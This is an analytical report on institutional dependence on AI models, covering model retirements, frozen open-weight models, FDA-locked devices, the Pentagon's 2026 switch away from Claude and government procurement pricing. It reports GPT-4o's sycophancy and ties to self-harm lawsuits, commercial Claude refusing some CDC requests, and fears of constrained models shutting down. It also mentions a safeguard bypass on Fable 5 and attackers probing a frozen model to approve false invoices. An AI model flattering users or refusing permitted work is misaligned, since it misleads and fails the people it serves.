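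On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. Many of them wanted to keep it permanently. They complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, felt different, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that look for signs of health problems and discourage close relationships with the model.

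There was also a serious argument for removing GPT-4o. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and that it featured in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. VentureBeat relayed one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because people resisted its removal only after it had become so good at pleasing them.

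The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. Business, enterprise and education customers had slightly longer, and could use it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how administrators can also switch some older models back on for a limited period after later retirements. API customers kept the dated versions of GPT-4o for most of another year.

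Some GPT-4o users had heard about its sycophancy and wanted the model anyway, which complicates the earlier assumption that buyers stay with a faulty model because they can't see the fault. The ability to retire a model also lets a provider remove a dangerous one from thousands of applications at once. A longer notice period would delay that, which is presumably why OpenAI makes an exception for safety.

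### Researchers and preserved weights

Retirement also prevents researchers from repeating each other's work. Verint's comparison of Claude 3 Haiku with its possible replacements appeared in 2026, but Anthropic retired the model on 20 April that year, so nobody can now rerun the test through Anthropic's own API. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's forum for archived answers and benchmark data from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo retired two years earlier, and nobody had replied by mid-November. Institutions can have the same difficulty. If a customer disputes a claim that a model assessed 18 months ago, the insurer may be unable to rerun that model to check whether it treats similar claims differently.

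Researchers want continued access to retired models. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown through its sales team, but few academics could afford this. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies, and it also mentions risks to safety and to the models' welfare. It has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for the long term. It says it hopes to make past models publicly available again someday, in some form, but it has set no date.

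Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* compares preserving a retired model's weights to keeping every discontinued product in a warehouse. Preservation makes it possible to investigate the model later. But customers can't send requests to stored weights, so preservation doesn't help an institution whose application stops working on the retirement date. An institution that needs the same model for longer has to negotiate for continued access or run an open-weight model itself.

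## Can an organisation keep the same model running for years?

An institution can keep a model running for as long as it likes if it has its own copy, because the developer can't withdraw that copy. Developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company gives less protection. Google Cloud also retires the open models it hosts, though the customer can look for another host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in late 2025. Hosts of the same model differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors, so a customer that switched would still have some retesting to do.

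### What ages around the file

A model needs inference software, the program that loads the parameters and computes the answers. The release notes for one popular choice, vLLM (*v0.29.0*, September 2026), list ten model architectures that it no longer supports, including MPT, from 2023, and Arctic, which Snowflake released in April 2024. An institution that runs one of these can stay on an older version of vLLM, but then it misses security fixes. For example, the same release stopped callers from tying up the server with an overlong field and stopped access keys from appearing in startup logs. vLLM's *Supported Models* describes a fallback that runs some models through a different library, but the institution would have to do more retesting because the code is different.

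Updates can also affect models that vLLM still supports. This update changed the default component that runs them and fixed a fault that silently corrupted results in some set-ups with several chips. A model's answers can therefore change even though its parameters haven't. They can also vary slightly depending on what other requests the server is handling at the time, unless the operator turns on a special mode.

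Hardware wears out, and new chips usually need new software. In February 2026 Amazon dropped support for vLLM's original engine in the software for its own AI chips and told customers to use the newer one (AWS Neuron, *Neuron no longer supports vLLM V0 starting with Neuron 2.28*, 2026). If the insurer's server fails in year six, the insurer may be unable to buy a chip that works with the version of vLLM it has kept.

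The model also becomes a fixed target. Attackers can download the same file and search for as long as they like for text that makes the model approve a false invoice. Any they find will keep working until the insurer adds a filter or changes the model.

Licences are a smaller worry. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) found that the most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, mostly have permissive licences. A licence such as Apache 2.0 doesn't expire. Some developers write their own terms, which a lawyer should read before the institution commits for years.

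A frozen model also learns nothing after its training ends. The insurer can solve most of this problem by putting this year's repair prices and policy wording into the prompt. Changes that nobody thinks to mention are harder to make up for, such as a new type of heat pump or a new way of forging invoices.

### What freezing costs

The imagined insurer can either rent a closed model for 8,000 a month and move to the provider's next version every 12 months, or run a frozen open-weight model on its own server. In this example, the two models are equally good at the start. The server needs 80 days of an engineer's time a year, which costs 500 a day, and the insurer updates its inference software once a year and retests afterwards.

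| Yearly cost | Rented, replaced every 12 months | Frozen, on the insurer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | 96,000 | 0 |
| Hardware and power | 0 | 30,000 |
| Engineers to run the server | 0 | 40,000 |
| Moving to the next version | 25,000 | 0 |
| Retesting after a software update | 0 | 12,000 |
| Total | 121,000 | 82,000 |

Freezing the model saves 39,000 a year, so the insurer would recover the 60,000 cost of leaving its provider in about a year and a half. Only 13,000 of that saving comes from avoiding migrations, because the frozen model needs retesting too. The rest comes from replacing a large usage bill with a fixed cost. If the insurer's usage fees were below 4,750 a month, renting would be cheaper. If it could rent an adequate open-weight model for 1,000 a month, it would spend 37,000 a year including the annual migration, less than half the cost of freezing. A small institution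 therefore needs a reason other than saving money to freeze a model.

The comparison also changes over time because the rented model improves. Suppose each year's version makes fewer mistakes and is worth 1,000 a month more to the insurer than the one before. By keeping the frozen model, the insurer loses nothing in the first year, 12,000 in the second and 48,000 in the fifth, when renting becomes the cheaper plan.

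### Do old open-weight models stay in use?

Download figures suggest that organisations do keep using the same model for years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the most downloaded open-weight models up to May 2026. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, led its size class with 152 million downloads, and Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, still made the top ten with 31 million. These are running totals, which favour older models. But total downloads of Meta's Llama family also rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, while Meta was releasing few new models.

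Yet on the OpenRouter marketplace, Llama's reported share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero that August. OpenRouter reported only the ten busiest open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was in the top ten.

The Hugging Face and OpenRouter figures measure different things. A Hugging Face download is any request for a model's files, and Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests and bots inflate the totals, especially for small models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) raises the same concern. Downloads can also understate use, since an institution may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and run it for years. A model on a hospital's closed network or inside a product sends nothing to Hugging Face or OpenRouter, so neither can show how many frozen models there are. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that there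 are few sources on the use of open models and few of them are reliable.

Li and colleagues had better evidence of production use, from the request logs of AI Ping, a service that measures and routes traffic to hosted open-weight models. In the last quarter of 2025, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 still led with 32 per cent of requests among the models they compared, ahead of the newer V3.2 with about 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B also kept some of its traffic after Alibaba released its successors. Li and colleagues suggest that customers keep a version that has passed their tests and suits their prompts, but say they lack the data on when each customer moved that would be needed to prove this. The logs also cover only one quarter, and most of the older models in them were about a year old, so they show some delay in upgrading but not that customers keep a model for a decade.

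### Locked medical algorithms

Medical devices are the strongest case for freezing a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Most are narrower systems than language models, and none used generative AI as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers generally lock the algorithm after authorisation, so it doesn't keep learning from patient data. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. The FDA generally requires another submission if the manufacturer wants to change the device later.

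A manufacturer can get around this by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The plan doesn't cover new medical uses or unrestricted replacement of the model (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*).

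Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how a plan works. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, some of them from the manufacturer, IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

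| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without it whom it correctly cleared (of 217) | 188 | 191 |

The two versions disagreed about ten patients. Judging by the totals, version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, so even this carefully controlled update introduced two new errors. The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only that version 2 not be worse by more than a set margin. To pass, version 2 had to meet the fixed minimums set for the original device, and the test had to rule out a fall of more than ten percentage points in either row. That margin is fairly generous, since ten points is about eight of the 83 patients with the disease.

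Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. If both counts were complete, only 15 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 would have had plans, which seems unlikely because the FDA first finalised its guidance in December 2024. The researchers probably used different methods, but by either count at least five in six devices had no plan.

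European rules also encourage manufacturers to freeze their models. An update can trigger a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The EU's AI Act already allows for changes planned in advance, and the proposed reform would add a similar provision to the rules for medical devices.

A locked model can become less accurate as patients, treatments and scanners change around it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because no single event is reportable. The paper tests an automatic warning on data from a sepsis study, using a score that compares new patients' measurements with those from the original hospital. With batches of at least 500 patients, the score flagged every batch from a second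 hospital and none from the first. But it would miss a change in what the same measurements mean for patients' health.

Manufacturers will find it harder to lock the model in a medical device if they rent a language model from another company. In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Covington (2026), the paper would require the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, whoever made the model inside it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency asked how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model. The FDA's options for handling such changes range from internal paperwork to FDA approval before each one. Under the stricter options, a manufacturer given 60 days' notice of a change by its provider might have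 to take its device off the market while it waited for approval. A manufacturer running its own copy of an open-weight model would avoid that.

### Do frozen models become permanent?

Freezing a model and renting one lead to different kinds of dependence:

| | Frozen copy | Rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the model ends | The institution, unless old software, failed hardware or a regulator forces it | The provider |
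| Who fixes a newly discovered flaw | The institution, if it hears about the flaw | The provider, for every customer at once |
| Whether the institution can reproduce old behaviour | Yes, if it also kept the software and settings | Only until the retirement date |
| Which dependence grows | Version dependence | Provider dependence |

One argument is that frozen models are the most likely to become permanent, because they have no set replacement date. A customer who rents a model has to practise migrating. In Kim's figures, late repairs were about twice as fast at later retirements, which suggests that practice helps. An insurer that freezes a model for eight years gets no such practice. After eight years, the engineers who wrote the prompts may have left, and the new models will differ from the old one far more than one version differs from the next. S would therefore be higher than the 25,000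 of a routine upgrade, and each year the insurer could put off paying it.

Fibresolve gives this argument some support. Version 2 keeps version 1's model and combines it with a new one. For patients whose lung capacity is unknown (29 of the 300), it uses version 1's model alone. The original model will probably stay in use as long as the product does. Where each change needs approval, adding to an approved model can be easier than removing it.

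The argument is weaker outside regulated products. Llama's fall on OpenRouter took seven months, and customers there could switch easily. By the insurer's own calculations, it is better to replace a frozen model after about four years, and some institutions will be pushed to do so sooner when support for its architecture is removed or servers fail. A model seems most likely to be kept permanently if it works tolerably well on a closed network or inside a device, where a change needs approval and nobody is comparing it with newer models.

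Such a model is also the only kind that anyone can study for long. The insurer's first test, on 3,000 old claims, put the rate of serious errors below about one in 1,000. If it checks another 3,000 each year and still finds no serious errors, it will have 15,000 clean results after five years, and the upper limit on the error rate will fall to about one in 5,000. At 200,000 claims a year, that lowers the maximum from about 200 serious errors a year to about 40. An insurer that changes its model every 12 months starts again from 3,000 each time. The calculation assumes that the kinds of claims don't change much and that software updates don't alter the answers.

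Mathematical verification depends even more on a fixed model, because a proof about one set of parameters may not hold for another. If researchers spent two years proving something about how a model handles payment limits, and the provider retired the model in the meantime, the proof would be of little use. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues could compare Fibresolve's two versions on the same patients because IMVARIA still had the first version.

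An institution can have much of this benefit without keeping the model in service indefinitely. The insurer could choose to retire the model at the end of year four, and practise switching to a new one on a sample of claims each year so that its staff know how. After that date, it could keep the model file and the software needed to run it on an isolated machine, to rerun old claims that customers dispute.

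## What happened when institutions were forced off Claude in 2026?

In 2026 the US government twice forced institutions to stop using Claude models on dates that neither they nor Anthropic had chosen. In February it told the armed forces and every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products. In June it restricted two new Claude models, and Anthropic withdrew them for all customers. Both orders can be treated as natural experiments on lock-in. The Pentagon had to leave Claude however hard it was to switch, so its case doesn't have the selection bias found in surveys of companies that chose to switch.

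### The dispute and the deadline

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

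Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the military used the model. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself.

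At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The second threat suggests that the Pentagon depended on the company to some degree, because a buyer that can easily leave has no need to force its supplier to stay. It may also have been a bargaining tactic. Hegseth said at the meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

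Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, in a post quoted by Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, Fortune (2026) reported. The deadline ran from a 6 March order by the Pentagon's chief information officer, which required staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By that count, the deadline was 2 September.

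### What people expected in March

Most of the forecasts come from a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March 2026, based on interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. One contractor said recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

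Replacing Claude seemed hardest in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Many of its prompts and workflows had been written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A Reuters source said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Staff had already gone back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks, such as querying large datasets.

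| Expected or reported in March 2026 | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recertification could take months | The whole move took about seven months |
| 12 to 18 months if a new system replaces an old one | An official reported 90 per cent done after six months |
| Palantir must rebuild parts of Maven | The same official said Maven had moved "months ago" |
| Some staff would delay, hoping for a settlement | No settlement came, and the Pentagon finished about a month late |
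| Claude was the best model and xAI's Grok was inconsistent | The official said Maven's users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok faster |

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, expected to finish the move by the end of September. He spoke on 10 September, 188 days after the removal order and eight days after the deadline. On 6 October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relayed a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and all other Anthropic products.

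Michael didn't explain whether his 90 per cent counted systems, users or amount of work. If it counted systems, the remainder could have been the awkward ones that everyone had put off, but the last tenth seems to have gone about as fast as the earlier work. At a steady pace from 6 March, with 90 per cent done in 188 days, the rest would take another 21 days and finish on 1 October.

### Why the move took seven months

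A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that models were simple to swap out and install, and the magazine estimated that the technical change took minutes. Approvals, integrations and retraining took the rest of the time. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

Signing a new supplier was also quick. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June, three months into the phase-out, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. At least half of the 180 days had therefore passed before testing was finished. Similarly, in the imagined insurer's budget, retesting,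 recertification and retraining together cost more than engineering.

Saunders's forecast of 12 to 18 months may still be right for the case he described, which was replacing one system with another. The Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting were for a clearance that covers the company, so a supplier that already has one doesn't repeat that step for each new model. The Pentagon also had an unusual advantage because it granted many of the approvals it needed, while an insurer or a hospital can't make its regulator move faster.

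The way the military used Claude probably made the move easier. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting freely. It worked on top of existing software, in a limited number of places, and had no connection to weapons. But developers had also built agents for searching data, which Reuters's sources expected to lose. A military that had handed more of its work to agents would have had more to rebuild.

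Some of the delay was deliberate. Reuters found staff who were replacing Claude slowly because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

This can be a sensible gamble. Suppose the insurer is under a similar ban. If it waits and the government lifts the ban, it saves the 60,000 cost of changing provider. If it waits and the ban stands, it has to rush, and might spend 20 working days without its claims system at 1,500 a day, an extra 30,000. Write p for the probability that the ban is lifted. Waiting pays if

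p × 60,000 > (1 − p) × 30,000

which means that p has to be above one in three. In March that was a reasonable guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of productive talks, and the California court later found that the Pentagon had told Anthropic "we are very close here" after the designation. Michael, on the other hand, had posted that the talks were dead. A six-month phase-out gives much less than six months of migration if the people responsible spend the first half of it waiting to see whether the order survives.

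Contractors had less freedom to delay. Soon after the ban, ten defence start-ups were already replacing Claude, McNamee reported. By 20 March, a colonel was saying that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in its version of Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026).

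### Did the military lose anything?

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. He said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the people building applications chose among them. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports his remark that the ability to switch models drives Palantir's commercial growth. Sankar therefore had a reason to describe the change as painless, as did Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, and neither man gave measurements.

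The accounts differ on timing. Michael's "months ago" puts Maven's move in July or earlier, so Palantir must have finished within weeks of the testing that was under way in June, or have gone first. 정 reports that the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was built into several systems. If the Pentagon stopped in early October, the delay was nearer to five weeks. Still, a delay for that reason is hard to reconcile with a change that nobody noticed.

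Sankar may have meant only military operations, but office work clearly suffered in the spring, when staff returned to spreadsheets and programmers lost Claude Code. Saunders called the change both a loss of productivity and an expense. In September a US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official mostly blamed the military's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which had no agents or API access at the time, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude.

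The opposite verdicts on model quality could both be true. The contractor who called Claude the best and Grok inconsistent was speaking in March, while Michael was describing what Maven's users thought of newer versions of ChatGPT six months later. In the switching inequality, g was negative for these users at the time of the ban and may have been positive by the time they had moved. A customer forced to leave the best supplier in a fast-moving market may not be worse off for long, although it cannot know this when it leaves.

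A satisfied user can also miss new errors. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. In a system that helps choose targets, a few regressions like those Xu and Wu found matter much more than which chatbot the users like. Neither Michael nor Sankar mentioned whether the Pentagon had looked for such regressions case by case.

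The Pentagon still faced suppliers' conditions after the switch. OpenAI first accepted the military's terms, but added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted after a backlash from its staff and the public.

### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. It also found, and the government conceded, that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

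The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

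The majority's fear has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Claude Gov has looser rules, so the problem depended on which version of Claude the agency used. There is less basis for fearing a remote shutdown, because the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the model is deployed in a national security system. In that respect, the Pentagon's copy was more like a frozen open-weight model than a rented one.

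The litigation moved too slowly to affect lock-in. By the August ruling, the Pentagon had done most of the work of leaving Claude, and by the time of any rehearing it will have used other models for months. A win for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven, because the California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Returning would also require retesting and recertifying Claude. In March, some contractors considered how to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly, which costs more at the time but reduces S for a return to Claude.

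### The June suspension

Anthropic's ordinary customers had no such protection from a sudden shutdown. The company released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June and withdrew them three days later, as Asia Times notes. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a US government export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone to be sure of complying. They stayed unavailable for almost three weeks.

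CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But a provider usually can't tell the nationality of the person behind a request from a customer's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Without such controls, a company with staff in several countries could lose the model for all its employees because of a rule that applies only to some.

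Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding. This is Anthropic's own description of evidence that the government had shared only verbally.

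The suspension was a weak test of dependence. Hardly any institution could have migrated to Fable 5 in three days, so most production systems must still have been running on older Claude models, which the order did not affect. A customer that had rushed to Fable 5 could go back by changing the model name and restoring the prompt it had stopped using that week. The insurer would have wasted 1,500 on three days of one engineer's migration work.

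The same order could have done far more harm a year later. If the insurer had tuned its claims system to Fable 5 and Anthropic had since retired the older models, the insurer would have had two options. It could wait for the government to relent, at a cost of 1,500 per working day, or 22,500 for three weeks. Or it could move to another model from the same provider for 25,000, plus the cost of the days without a system. Waiting would have been cheaper, but the insurer could not have known that on 12 June, when nobody could say how long the suspension would last. If it had already tested a backup model, it would not have had to guess.

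Anthropic's promise to give notice before retiring a model did not help its customers on 12 June, because a retirement policy only limits what the provider chooses to do. An institution that plans its fallback around the provider's notice period is unprotected if an export order or the discovery of a dangerous fault ends access without notice.

### Which dependence did each removal test?

| | Pentagon phase-out | June suspension |
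|---|---|---|
| What went | Every Anthropic product | Two models |
| How long users had relied on it | Up to about two years | Three days |
| Notice | 180 days | None |
| What remained | Rivals' models, once approved | All other Claude models and all rivals' models |
| Main dependence tested | Provider | Version, though barely |

The Pentagon's experience is the best evidence so far that a large institution can overcome dependence on a provider, even with classified systems, prompts tuned to one model and reluctant staff. The switch took about seven months and an order from the president. Its cost is unknown, and all the department got in return was newer models that it could have bought anyway. Without the order, the Pentagon would probably have stayed with Claude much longer, since its users liked the model and its technical staff hated the change. There was therefore lock-in in the economist's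 sense, but a determined buyer could break it within a year.

Dependence on a particular version of Claude was harder for outsiders to see, because switching to another company's model also means giving up a familiar version. Palantir had to adapt prompts and workflows, and operators had to learn where the new models fail. Each new version of Claude would have required the same kind of work, but less of it.

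Neither case tested task dependence. The Pentagon replaced one AI model with several others and used manual work as a stopgap for some tasks. If anything, its reliance on AI grew during the phase-out. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Sankar claimed that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four, assuming ten eight-hour working days. Sankar's company sells the software, so the figure is best treated as a claim. But even if it is ten times too high, a commander who had to stop using AI could not find enough planners to replace it in six months. Keeping enough manual skill to work without AI is a separate problem from changing suppliers.

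Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely solely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. It now has several, and its users have begun to learn how each one behaves, so they will have less to learn the next time the Pentagon drops a supplier.

Other institutions lack much of what made this possible. Rival developers wanted the Pentagon's business badly enough to sign a contract the same day. Palantir, whose Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, had a strong incentive to do the rebuilding quickly. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the transition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which cites Anthropic's court filing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A regional hospital that lost its provider would have to ask for such an extension. If the model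 were part of an approved medical device, the hospital would also have to wait for the manufacturer to choose a replacement and, in many cases, for the regulator to accept it.

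## Does government purchasing tie agencies to AI suppliers?

The Pentagon stopped using Claude only after the president ordered it to. Such orders are rare, and without one, how easily an agency can leave a supplier depends largely on how it bought the model.

Suppose a supplier offers a benefits agency with 5,000 staff an AI assistant for a year at almost no cost. Security officers approve the product, staff take the supplier's training course, and programmers connect the assistant to the agency's case files. At the end of the year the supplier asks for a normal price. To switch suppliers, the agency would have to approve another product, retrain its staff and connect the files again. It would also have to hold a competition among suppliers, which might not finish before the old contract expires.

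### Why a supplier might charge almost nothing

Economists explain such offers with a two-period model. Suppose several suppliers have equally good assistants, each would spend c a year on serving the agency, and changing supplier would cost the agency s. In year two the agency already has a supplier. A rival won't charge less than c, because the model has no third year in which to recover the loss. Leaving would therefore cost the agency c + s, and its present supplier can charge just under that:

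p₂ = c + s

In year one the agency has no supplier yet, and all of them want the profit of s that comes later. They undercut one another until the first year's loss equals the present value of the second year's profit. With a yearly discount rate r,

p₁ = c − s/(1 + r)

If c is $600,000, s is $550,000 and r is 10 per cent, the agency pays $100,000 in the first year and $1,150,000 in the second. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". The agency isn't overcharged over the two years, since its payments have a present value of about $1,145,000, the same as if it had paid $600,000 each year. But switching costs can still keep it from moving to a better product. Suppose a rival releases a safer assistant in year two that is worth $400,000 a year more to the agency. An agency that budgets one year at a time will reject it every year, because the $550,000 cost of switching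 exceeds one year's benefit, even though the switch would pay for itself in under 17 months.

The result depends on several assumptions. If the agency has already approved a second assistant and some of its staff use it, the switching cost s might be only $100,000, and the current supplier can add no more than that to its price. Having many rivals doesn't help if moving to any of them would cost $550,000. If the contract fixes the second year's price at $600,000, the supplier can't earn back a first-year discount, so it won't offer one. A supplier that must charge all customers the same price can't raise it for existing customers without putting off new ones. If the analysis covered more years, rivals could also offer cheap trials to cover part of s.

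The agency does worst when only one supplier has security approval at the start. That supplier faces no competition in year one, so it can keep all its later profit without offering an initial discount.

### The OneGov deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can use. In August 2025, under its OneGov programme, GSA (2025) announced that any participating agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, including staff training. A GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* confirmed that the $1 price covered every user in an agency. The previous price was $191 per user a year.

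Anthropic charged $1 per user, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026). The difference from OpenAI's price hardly matters in practice, because the imagined benefits agency would have paid OpenAI $1 and Anthropic $5,000, compared with $955,000 for ChatGPT at the old price.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
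|---|---|---|---|
| First price | $1 per agency | $1 per user | $0.47 per agency |
| Original end date | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Extended to | Not extended | 31 October 2026 | 15 November 2026, then 28 February 2027 |
| New terms | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 | 40% off usage | None yet |
| Minimum spend under new terms | None | None | – |

In the two-period model, a first-year price of zero means that the supplier expects s to be slightly more than a year's cost of serving the customer. The OneGov prices aren't enough to support that conclusion, because a lightly used assistant costs little to run and a developer may value the publicity of having the government as a customer.

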